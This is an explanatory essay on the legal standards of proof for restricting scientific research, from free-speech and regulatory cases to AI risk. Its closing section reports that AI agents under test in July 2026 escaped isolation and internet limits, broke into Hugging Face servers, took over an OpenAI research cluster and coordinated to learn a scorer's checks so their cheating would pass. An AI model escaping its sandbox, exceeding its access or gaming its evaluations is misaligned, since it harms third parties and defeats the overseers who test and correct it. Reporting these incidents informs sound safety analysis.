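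Ram first applies her argument to germline editing, which changes the genes in embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. After Chinese researchers reported editing human embryos in 2015, some scientists called for a ban that would also cover laboratory research, mainly because they worried that doctors would one day use the technique to make babies. Ram thinks a state could ban that use because it has a strong interest in the health of future children. But laboratory research on embryos that nobody will implant threatens those children only by teaching people how to edit embryos, so a ban on the research would work by suppressing knowledge. She compares such a ban to punishing a journalist for broadcasting a phone call that someone else recorded illegally, which the Supreme Court refused to allow in 2001.

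Whether a ban on cloning embryos for medical research is constitutional can depend on the government's reason for it. Some members of Congress wanted a ban because the research would make cloning babies easier. Ram considers that aim constitutionally suspect, on the same grounds as a ban on laboratory gene editing. Others worried about the women who would supply the eggs. Extracting eggs is painful and occasionally dangerous, and the South Korean researcher Woo Suk Hwang had obtained more than 2,000 from 129 women, including a junior member of his team. A ban meant to protect these women would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, the test Ram applies. Rules on informed consent would interfere with less research, but the test doesn't require a legislature to choose the mildest measure.

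Two states could therefore pass the same ban for different purposes, and only one would break the law. Ram admits that identifying a legislature's purpose is not straightforward, though courts do it in other cases. A well-advised legislator would defend the ban as protection for egg donors and not mention a fear of cloned babies. Her test may therefore work best against legislators who are open about what they fear, which is odd for a theory about public knowledge.

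Looking at the government's reasons works better for dangerous viruses, because there different reasons lead to different rules. Ram thinks a ban meant to keep terrorists from using the results would probably fail, unless people could use the knowledge only for harm. She also accepts that the government may stop an experiment if it could meet the harder test for stopping publication of the results. A rule against experiments from which a virus might escape is different, since it guards against the virus rather than what people might learn from it. On her reasoning, a state could close an unsafe laboratory more easily than it could forbid a safe one to study the same virus.

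The Supreme Court has not adopted Ram's test. Even under the test, a government could restrict research to prevent an accident, and it would not have to prove that it had chosen the mildest restriction available.

### The bird-flu papers and the power of grants

After experiments in 2011 made bird flu spread between ferrets, a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details of the two papers describing the work. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (Kraemer and Gostin, 2012) concluded that the request was constitutional because the journals were free to refuse it. Officials might have violated the First Amendment if they had forced the researchers to stop or the journals to withhold the details. Even an informal threat to prosecute or cut funding could have violated it.

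Journals sometimes refuse such requests. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* declined a government request not to publish a mathematical model of botulinum toxin in the milk supply. In the bird-flu case, the advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full. No court had to decide whether the government could have forced the journals to comply.

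Most American controls on research have been conditions on federal money. Ram thinks the government can probably refuse to fund an experiment without a First Amendment problem, since it can't fund everything. It has less freedom to use a grant to keep researchers quiet. Kraemer and Gostin describe a 1991 case in which Stanford University objected to a confidentiality clause in a federal contract for research on an artificial heart. The clause required researchers to get approval before publishing preliminary findings. The government said this would protect patients from unproven claims, but the court sided with Stanford.

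It is hard to predict which such conditions courts will uphold. The Supreme Court has let the government forbid doctors in a federally funded programme to counsel patients about abortion. But in 2013 it struck down a requirement that American groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS declare their opposition to prostitution. One difference is that the prostitution rule controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. A funding condition that restricted a university's privately funded publications would be vulnerable for a similar reason.

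Kraemer and Gostin also worry about classification. The government can usually silence someone who learned a secret through a security clearance. If classification alone determined whether the government could silence a scientist, officials could suppress an awkward finding by classifying it, and scientists would find that decision hard to challenge. Kraemer and Gostin prefer to have committees at research institutions review dangerous projects under clear federal standards, as such committees already did for recombinant DNA.

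### The hydrogen bomb article

American courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. Readers can judge whether a magazine was punished fairly for an article it published, but they may never find out what was in an article that a judge blocked. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that a government could block publication only in exceptional cases, such as to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

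A judge found an exceptional case eight years later, in *United States v. The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing his article. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information can be restricted data even if a private citizen worked it out himself.

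In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the article. He doubted that it would let a reader build a bomb at home, but thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He said the Pentagon Papers case was different because those papers were about past events, and because here Congress had specifically authorised courts to stop people from disclosing restricted data.

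The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

Warren's reasoning will appeal to anyone who wants to restrict research because of an uncertain catastrophe. He let the size of the possible loss make up for the low odds, without estimating how likely the article was to cause a nuclear war. But the case is a weak precedent. Warren was one trial judge issuing a preliminary order, and no higher court ruled on whether he was right. The danger was also quite specific, because everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. And Warren restrained only publication. Morland had done his research by reading and asking questions, so nobody claimed that it had been dangerous in itself.

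### When a program is speech

Computer code makes it harder to separate speech from conduct, because the same program can explain an idea to a person and make a machine act on it. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A computer usually has to translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that the machine can run but almost nobody reads.

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, because officials had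 almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get prompt court review.

This decision is no longer law, though people often cite it as having established that code is speech. A few months after issuing it, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. The judges had left open whether object code is speech, because Bernstein had written Snuffle in source code. Mark and Scher incorrectly write that the court rejected the idea. The judges did say that much software is surely not expressive.

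Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code without a licence, but not the same code in electronic form. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that the code was mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, reversed that ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate, as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. The judges added that the government could still regulate what the code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard, because the government had just changed them.

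This decision still stands, but it helps programmers less than it first seems to, because Junger won protection under a test that the government often passes.

The government did pass intermediate scrutiny in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley published a hackers' magazine whose website carried DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, accepted that code can be speech and, unlike the Ninth Circuit, included object code. But someone who downloads DeCSS can unlock a film with a few clicks without understanding how the program works. The judges held that the law targeted this function, not any idea in the code. They applied that test and upheld an order that banned Corley from posting the program or linking to it.

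A more recent decision gives code even less protection. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, unanimously affirmed the dismissal of the company's complaint on 12 February 2026, according to the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The court held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". To decide whether code is expressive, judges should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose, according to News2A's *Newly Composed Third Circuit Issues Decision in NJ Case Regarding 3D Files*. The company had not given the court enough facts to answer those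 questions.

Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, written by gun-control lawyers who welcomed the result, notes that the Third Circuit distinguished code from musical scores. The Sixth Circuit had relied on a comparison between the two. A programmer in New Jersey may now have to show that her code expresses something before any First Amendment test applies. The challengers asked for a rehearing in March, according to the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), and by late June they were asking the Supreme Court for more time to appeal.

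These courts all agreed that a program's function can weaken its protection. A scientist who publishes code to explain a method has a much better case for protection than a company that distributes the same code for customers to use. It is less clear how this applies to the numbers inside an AI model, which no programmer writes and hardly anyone can read.

### A right to compute

Some state legislators have tried to protect technology by statute. Montana passed the first Right to Compute law in April 2025. Under the codified section, the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), state and local governments may restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." In effect, the legislature chose strict scrutiny for a subject that would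 otherwise often get rational-basis review.

Supporters of the law still misquote it. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, adds the words "in public health or safety" after "compelling government interest". Those words appeared in drafts but not in the enacted text. The center also says the law requires a mechanism to shut down AI systems, but the legislature had replaced that requirement with one for a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

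The missing words change what the state may do. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve through less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and data-centre nuisances such as noise. Montana can therefore regulate for some reasons that have little to do with health or safety. The preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some powerful uses of computing may pose a high risk to the public. But an official who feared an unspecified danger would struggle to show that a restriction was "demonstrably necessary".

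The law also has a large gap, because it protects computing only "for lawful purposes". If Montana made it a crime to train a certain kind of AI model, the state could argue that training one was no longer lawful. A court might well reject that argument, since the protection would mean very little if any new ban could remove it. Even then, a later legislature could repeal the law or pass an exception. The sponsors tried to give the law firmer support by declaring that the property and free-speech clauses of Montana's constitution already contain a right to use computers, but courts will decide whether they do.

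Other states have been slower to pass right-to-compute laws than supporters hoped. New Hampshire would have been the second state to enact one, according to *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, a page by ALEC Action, which promotes a model version. But Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* reported in June 2026 that the bill did not become law. Ohio and South Carolina were also considering bills in early 2026.

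None of these laws could stop a federal restriction. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, and Montana's act expressly does not change federal law. If Congress paused the training of large AI models, a company could not escape the pause by moving its computers to Montana. The act could protect the company only from restrictions imposed by Montana and its towns and counties.

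### Constitutions that name science

Several legal systems outside the United States protect research by name. Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be "free of constraint". In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on this article when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven most of the Central European University out of Budapest.

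Despite Article 13's wording, a government may limit the freedom by law under Article 52 of the Charter if the limit is proportionate, leaves the core of the right intact, and either serves a recognised public interest or protects other people's rights. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, but it binds member states only when they are carrying out EU law.

A Dutch dispute shows how little a clause of this kind may help in practice. American officials only asked the journals to leave out details of the bird-flu experiments, but the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, under EU rules about goods and knowledge with military uses. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence in 2012. A Dutch court later agreed that he had needed one. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether he had. An American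 official who tried the same thing would have faced the heavy presumption against prior restraints.

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, takes a similar approach. In Article 15(3), governments promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Article 4 lets them limit the treaty's rights by law, but only as far as the nature of the rights permits and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020, the committee that monitors the treaty said that governments should also apply the precautionary principle to science, but that the principle should not prevent beneficial progress. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it, so an American scientist cannot rely on it in court.

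Germany's protection is the strongest of the three. Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, states that research "shall be free", and no clause lets the legislature limit this freedom, as one does for ordinary speech. The Federal Constitutional Court reads Article 5(3) to cover any serious and planned attempt to find the truth, whether or not a professor makes it. The legislature can still restrict research, but only to protect something else the constitution values, such as life, health, human dignity or the environment.

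Legal protection for research still leaves room for precaution. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld federal rules on genetically modified crops that the state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged. The rules included a public register of the fields where the crops were grown, including those used for field trials. The court agreed that the rules interfered with research, but held that where scientists had not settled the long-term risks, the legislature could make its own assessment and act on it without first proving that the crops were dangerous.

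Germany also restricts some research far more severely than the United States. Under its Embryo Protection Act of 1990, a scientist who uses a human embryo for research can go to prison for up to three years, even if the work is privately funded. In California, the same scientist could legally do this work with private money. Voters there amended the state constitution in 2004 to include a right to conduct stem cell research, and state law also protects cloning embryos for medical research.

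## How much evidence of danger must a government show?

The German judges who upheld the crop rules in 2010 let the legislature act before anybody had shown that the crops were dangerous. American judges are at least as lenient with a legislature that restricts ordinary business. They require more evidence from a government agency, and often still more when a restriction burdens speech. Evidence that justifies one restriction can therefore be insufficient for another, even when the danger is the same.

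### Congress can act on a guess

In 1984 Congress required cable television companies to get a local licence, called a franchise. It exempted systems that served only buildings with a common owner and didn't run wires across public land such as streets. Some small companies put a satellite dish on one roof and wired neighbouring buildings with other owners, so they still needed a franchise. They sued, arguing that the distinction was arbitrary. An appeals court asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for facts that would justify it. The FCC replied that it knew of no good reason beyond those one of the judges had suggested, and the court ruled for the companies.

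The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Justice Thomas wrote that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." He offered two possible reasons for the law. Systems in commonly owned buildings might be too small to be worth regulating, and the first company to put a dish on a block with several owners might gain a local monopoly. The justices did not ask whether either reason was true.

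Under this test, the challenger has to rule out every conceivable reason for the law. Suppose a company wanted to overturn a ban on training large AI models, and no protected right was involved. It would have to show that nobody could rationally think such training dangerous, and it can't disprove a danger that nobody has described. Under strict scrutiny, the same uncertainty would count against the government.

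Congress also has wide freedom to decide whom a law covers. The Supreme Court called the exact position of the line between who is covered and who is not "virtually unreviewable", because a legislature has to draw it somewhere and may deal with a problem one step at a time. A developer whose model is just above a training-compute threshold would not win a challenge by showing that a model just below the threshold is equally dangerous.

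Justice Stevens agreed with the result but complained that the "conceivable" test is "tantamount to no review at all" (his opinion is included in FindLaw's copy of the U.S. Supreme Court ruling). He wanted a better explanation when Congress burdens one group and spares a similar one. No other justice joined him. The majority answered that voters will eventually correct foolish laws. That is reasonable for cable franchises, since customers notice their bills, but voters can't easily correct a ban when its main harm is that a discovery was never made.

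The best-known judicial statement about scientific uncertainty comes from a criminal case, *Marshall v. United States* (1974), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that where Congress faces "medical and scientific uncertainties, legislative options must be especially broad". Robert Marshall, who had pleaded guilty to entering a bank intending to commit a felony, asked for treatment as a narcotics addict instead of prison. A 1966 law excluded anyone with two or more earlier felony convictions, and Marshall had three. Doctors disagreed about whether any treatment worked. Six justices upheld the exclusion, and three dissented.

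That sentence is a weaker precedent for banning research than it looks. The majority stressed that the treatment programme was experimental and that the exclusion was not directed "against" anyone. Marshall had lost only a chance at a benefit, which is less serious than a company losing its business because it has to close its laboratory.

*United States v. Kiffer* (1973) comes closer to a ban on research. Defendants convicted under the federal marijuana laws argued that the science didn't support the prohibition. The Second Circuit said that courts should review such prohibitions "with caution and restraint". It upheld the ban partly because the statute let officials reclassify a drug as the evidence changed, according to a summary of the decision. Fifty years later marijuana was still in the strictest category, so a power to reconsider a ban doesn't ensure that officials will use it.

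Congress may therefore restrict an industry without showing a specific threat when no protected right is at stake. It still needs a constitutional power to act, but its power over interstate commerce easily covers companies that sell AI nationwide. It must also pay for property it takes and define any crime clearly. Mark and Scher expect few due-process problems with a licensing scheme for AI. They advise lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, presumably because a company can demand a fair procedure before it loses something the law has already given it.

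### Agencies must find a significant risk

Agencies get less freedom because their officials are unelected and have only the powers that Congress gives them. The leading case concerns benzene, a liquid found in motor fuel and used in manufacturing. Workers who breathe a lot of it can develop leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

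OSHA had strong evidence that benzene was harmful well above 10 parts per million, but very little that it was harmful at or below that level. It still set the lowest limit that industry could achieve, because its policy was to presume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe. OSHA estimated that employers would need to invest about $266 million in equipment, and by its figures about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

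In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene by five votes to four. No opinion had majority support. Justice Stevens concluded in a plurality opinion that the statute allowed OSHA to act only against a significant risk. OSHA had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not", and industry did not have to prove that benzene was safe.

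Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene significant. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and he left it to the agency, in the first instance, to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

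An industry witness had testified that exposure at current levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is much nearer to the petrol example than to the water one. OSHA might have done better to accept its opponents' figure and call the risk significant, but it refused to rely on the estimate and said that nobody could calculate the benefits precisely.

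To meet the significant-risk requirement, an agency must show that it is more likely than not that a significant risk exists, but the harm itself can be unlikely. OSHA could act on a one-in-a-thousand risk if the evidence showed that the risk was probably about that large. It could also choose assumptions that erred on the side of safety, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) reads the decision as requiring OSHA to quantify the risk, and warns that this requirement suits some aspects of climate change poorly. Stevens wanted enough quantification to show that a risk was significant, but he said the agency need not calculate an exact probability. Justice Powell, whose vote was necessary for the result, wrote that the statute doesn't require numbers where no known method can produce them.

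Even on Powell's reading, an agency facing an unspecified risk would struggle to justify a restriction. Experts could testify that an AI model might do something terrible, but the agency would still have to explain why the risk was significant rather than merely conceivable. OSHA eventually estimated the risk from benzene and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The demand for evidence had delayed the rule by nine years, and the delay harmed workers.

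The required evidence also depends on how heavy the restriction is. Stevens suggested that OSHA could order air monitoring and medical tests even below the level it had shown to be dangerous, because the results would show whether its assumptions were right. OSHA later took a similar approach in cottonseed mills. According to a Justice Department brief, experts agreed that the dust there had some biological effect and unanimously recommended medical checks, but the Secretary of Labor found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that would be reduced by a lower dust limit. OSHA required the checks without tightening the limit, and an appeals court upheld them in 1987. A similar argument would support requiring AI developers to test their models and report the results even when there isn't enough evidence to justify stopping training.

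### Acting on suggestive evidence

A statute can also require less proof. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. Lead was known to be poisonous, but people also absorbed it from food, water and old paint, so nobody could say exactly how much of the harm came from cars. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and makers of lead additives challenged the order in court.

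The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost at first. *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1975), a ruling by three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, required factual proof that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

The full court withdrew that decision and upheld the EPA's rules by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp v Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that such agencies are "unequipped with crystal balls" and must sometimes work with "little or no evidence at all." He reasoned that people can be in danger before they are harmed, so the EPA could act against whatever "will endanger" health without proving actual harm. It could combine several suggestive studies even if none was conclusive, and it could act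 on a lower probability of harm if the possible harm was greater.

That last step appeals to anyone worried about an unlikely catastrophe, but the EPA had far more than "little or no evidence". Scientists knew what lead did to the body, how it got from exhaust pipes into people and how to measure it in blood. They disagreed mainly about the dose. *Ethyl* therefore supports acting against a fairly specific threat before the proof is complete, but it is weaker support for acting when nobody can describe the threat. Scientists later found that lead harmed children in smaller amounts than most had suspected, which supported the EPA's position.

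The difference between *Ethyl* and the Benzene case comes largely from the wording of the statutes. OSHA's statute required a rule to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and the plurality took this to imply that a workplace had to be unsafe before OSHA could regulate it. In 1977 Congress moved further towards *Ethyl* by letting the EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. A legislature that wants an agency to act early against AI could use similar words, but it would also have to specify the dangers for the agency to win in court.

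### Clear authority from Congress

An agency with excellent evidence can still lose in court if Congress never gave it the authority to act. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to stop the EPA from relying on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. A rule requiring companies to get permission to train AI models would probably raise a major question too, so an agency could hardly base it on an old consumer-protection law.

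This is largely why Mark and Scher think Congress must legislate first. They allow that emergency powers might cover a true emergency, but approval regulation is supposed to prevent one. They also worry that even an agency with clear authority may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made the wording of statutes even more important. For forty years, under Chevron deference, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Now they must decide for themselves what the statute means, unless Congress has left the choice to the agency. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit gave "substantial deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", according to a summary of the decision. To get the same latitude today, an agency would need a statute that clearly grants it.

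Agencies still have more freedom to judge facts. In 2021 the Supreme Court let the FCC loosen its limits on owning television stations, although the FCC had only fragmentary data about how this would affect stations owned by women and minorities. The law firm Severson notes that the FCC asked the public for data, received none and then made a reasonable prediction. The same test applies to a new restriction, but an industry facing one has a strong incentive to submit data against it.

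### When a restriction burdens speech

Cable television also shows how much more a government must prove when speech is involved. In 1993, the Supreme Court told the rooftop-dish companies in *Beach* that Congress needed no evidence. But a 1992 law requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations limited the companies' control over what they showed, so in 1994 the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. Several justices could not tell from the evidence whether broadcasters were in danger, and the Court sent the case back for more facts. Gathering them took 18 months, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System Inc. v. F.C.C* (1997), and the law then survived.

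The Supreme Court required stronger evidence in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) than in *Turner*. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. Because the law singled out games by their content, the Court applied strict scrutiny and required a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. California cited psychological studies showing that children behaved slightly more aggressively just after playing, for example by making louder noises. The majority said that the studies showed correlation rather than cause, and that one of the state's own experts had found similar effects from cartoons. California argued that under *Turner* a legislature may make predictions from conflicting studies. The majority rejected this because *Turner* was not a strict-scrutiny case.

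In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law based on a prediction of harm. Congress had ordered the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell its American business or see the app banned in the United States. The government feared that China would use the app to collect data on some 170 million American users. TikTok replied that the government had not shown that China had done so. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted the government's judgement that China might demand the data in future, and said that officials need not wait for the harm to happen.

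*Brown* and *TikTok* came out differently for three reasons. First, the justices applied a more lenient test in *TikTok* because they read the law as aimed at who controlled the app, whereas California had objected to what the games depicted. Second, judges tend to defer to the government on national security, partly because officials have intelligence that courts lack. Third, millions of children had already played violent games, so researchers should have been able to find any serious harm, but no study could test a prediction about what the Chinese government would do.

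One problem with the deference in *TikTok* is that President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law after the decision, which casts doubt on how urgent the danger was. But the threat was still quite specific, even though its likelihood was uncertain. The government could name the country, the company, the data and the Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with intelligence work.

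Courts could therefore apply very different tests to a limit on AI training. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. If they are right about the weights, a cap on the computing power used to produce them might not burden speech, and the government would need only a conceivable reason for it. Even if a court found that the cap did burden speech, it would apply regardless of the content the model was trained to produce, so the test would probably be closer to the one in *TikTok* than to the stricter one in *Brown*. A ban on publishing a training method would have to satisfy the much stricter rules on prior restraint.

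It is less certain how far judges would defer to the government's fears about AI. If the government warned that China would steal a model, its argument would resemble the one in *TikTok*. If it warned that an American company might lose control of its own model, officials could still call this a matter of national security, but judges might reasonably ask to see the company's test results, which both sides can examine, unlike a foreign government's plans.

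### Precaution in European courts

European judges have developed a more uniform test for uncertain dangers. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that similar human medicines would stop working. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only company making the drug, sued.

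In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld a ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin as an animal feed additive. It held that officials could act before they fully knew how real or serious a risk was. But they could not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They also could not demand proof of zero risk, because no product can be proven risk-free. They had to get a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and if they rejected their own scientific committee's conclusion, they needed scientific reasons of comparable quality.

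*Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003) applied a similar rule to a national government. Companies had put foods from genetically modified maize on the EU market through a simplified procedure for foods much like existing ones. Italy suspended sales in 2000, although its health institute had found no danger to consumers in the available evidence. The EU's Court of Justice held that a country could temporarily suspend sales of such foods without full proof of harm, but only if the most complete risk assessment possible had found specific evidence of a possible danger. It left an Italian court to decide whether Italy had met this test.

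Both rulings let governments act on much less than certainty, but they require more evidence than *Beach* requires of an American legislature. The Council had to point to scientific evidence for its ban, while Congress could have banned the same drug on a guess. In practice the difference may be smaller, because EU judges usually intervene only when officials have made an obvious error, and American legislators tend to collect evidence anyway, if only to persuade each other.

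A European court would probably not call the risk from mirror bacteria purely hypothetical. Nobody has observed any harm from them, but scientists can check much of the predicted route to harm against known biology. A ban based on the fear that some future field of science will produce something terrible would probably fail, because that fear has no such support.

### Can international law require regulation?

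Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments are required, not just permitted, to act on uncertain evidence. They say experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally accept that the probability isn't zero. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. Human rights treaties also oblige states to protect life, including from private companies. They conclude that these rules together require states to regulate the development of AI.

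The argument is weakest where it joins precaution to the right to life. The United Nations committee that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights says states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life. Precaution is meant to cover threats that nobody can yet establish. Druzin and colleagues use it to extend the states' duty to dangers that may not be foreseeable, but a government could accept both rules without accepting the combination. They could reply that extinction is foreseeable because so many experts are warning about it. But the EU courts would treat such a warning as hypothetical unless a scientific assessment supported it.

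The legal status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. Druzin and colleagues concede that its "exact legal contours" remain debated. It appears in many environmental treaties, but the United States has long denied that it binds states in general, and the International Court of Justice has never clearly held that it does. Few governments have accepted extending it from pollution to AI.

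Their evidence about probability is weaker than it first appears. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The survey did not measure how likely the researchers thought this was, so it does not support their claim that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or more. A probability above zero also proves very little, since the same could be said of the black hole that some people feared the Large Hadron Collider would create.

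Even if the duty exists, it may not demand much. A state could claim to have met it by requiring safety reports, and the article's argument from uncertainty does not show that the state must do more. The duty would also be hard to enforce. The United States ratified the treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, but declared that its main provisions would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation. So a citizen who thought Congress was ignoring the danger could not use the treaty to get a court to order a pause.

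### Proof required by decision-maker

| Decision-maker | Right at stake | Proof required | Leading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US legislature regulating business | None with special protection | A conceivable reason, with no evidence | *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) |
| OSHA limiting a toxic substance | None with special protection | Substantial evidence that a significant risk is more likely than not | Benzene case (1980) |
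| EPA under a statute that says "endanger" | None with special protection | Suggestive evidence and a reasoned prediction | *Ethyl* (1976) |
| Congress burdening speech for reasons unrelated to content | Free speech | Substantial evidence of a real problem | *Turner* (1997) |
| Congress doing so on grounds of national security | Free speech | A reasonable prediction, with deference to officials | *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) |
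| US legislature restricting speech for its content | Free speech | A direct causal link to harm | *Brown* (2011) |
| EU institutions banning a product | Property and freedom to do business | A scientific assessment showing more than a hypothetical risk | *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) |
| EU member state suspending an approved food | Free movement of goods | Specific evidence from as complete an assessment as possible | *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003) |

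## Does advanced AI research pose a specific threat?

How much proof a government needs depends partly on which danger from AI it cites. A model might break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. People might lose control of it. AI might also come to do so much AI research that nobody could check the results in time. Evidence for one of these dangers may be very weak evidence for another.

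The four dangers also differ in how specific they are and in whether they can arise before release, when deployment rules would not yet apply.

| Danger | Cause and route | Victims and timing | Likelihood | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | Documented | Owners of connected computers, now | Partly measured for small break-ins | Yes, several times |
| Help with biological weapons | Well described | Anyone exposed; date unknown | One trial, of older models | Mainly through theft or misuse by staff |
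| Loss of human control | Brief cases documented, lasting loss predicted | Possibly everybody; date disputed | Expert estimates differ at least tenfold | Yes |
| AI research that outruns oversight | Partly observed, partly inferred | Possibly everybody; date disputed | No agreed estimate | Yes |

### Break-ins during testing

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through a long task without a person directing each step. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, but five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

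*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an attack by AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, an exam in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both limits. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Several models were involved, but an internal research model that the company never meant to release drove most of the attack. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

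At OpenAI's invitation, two outside investigators from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible exam tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

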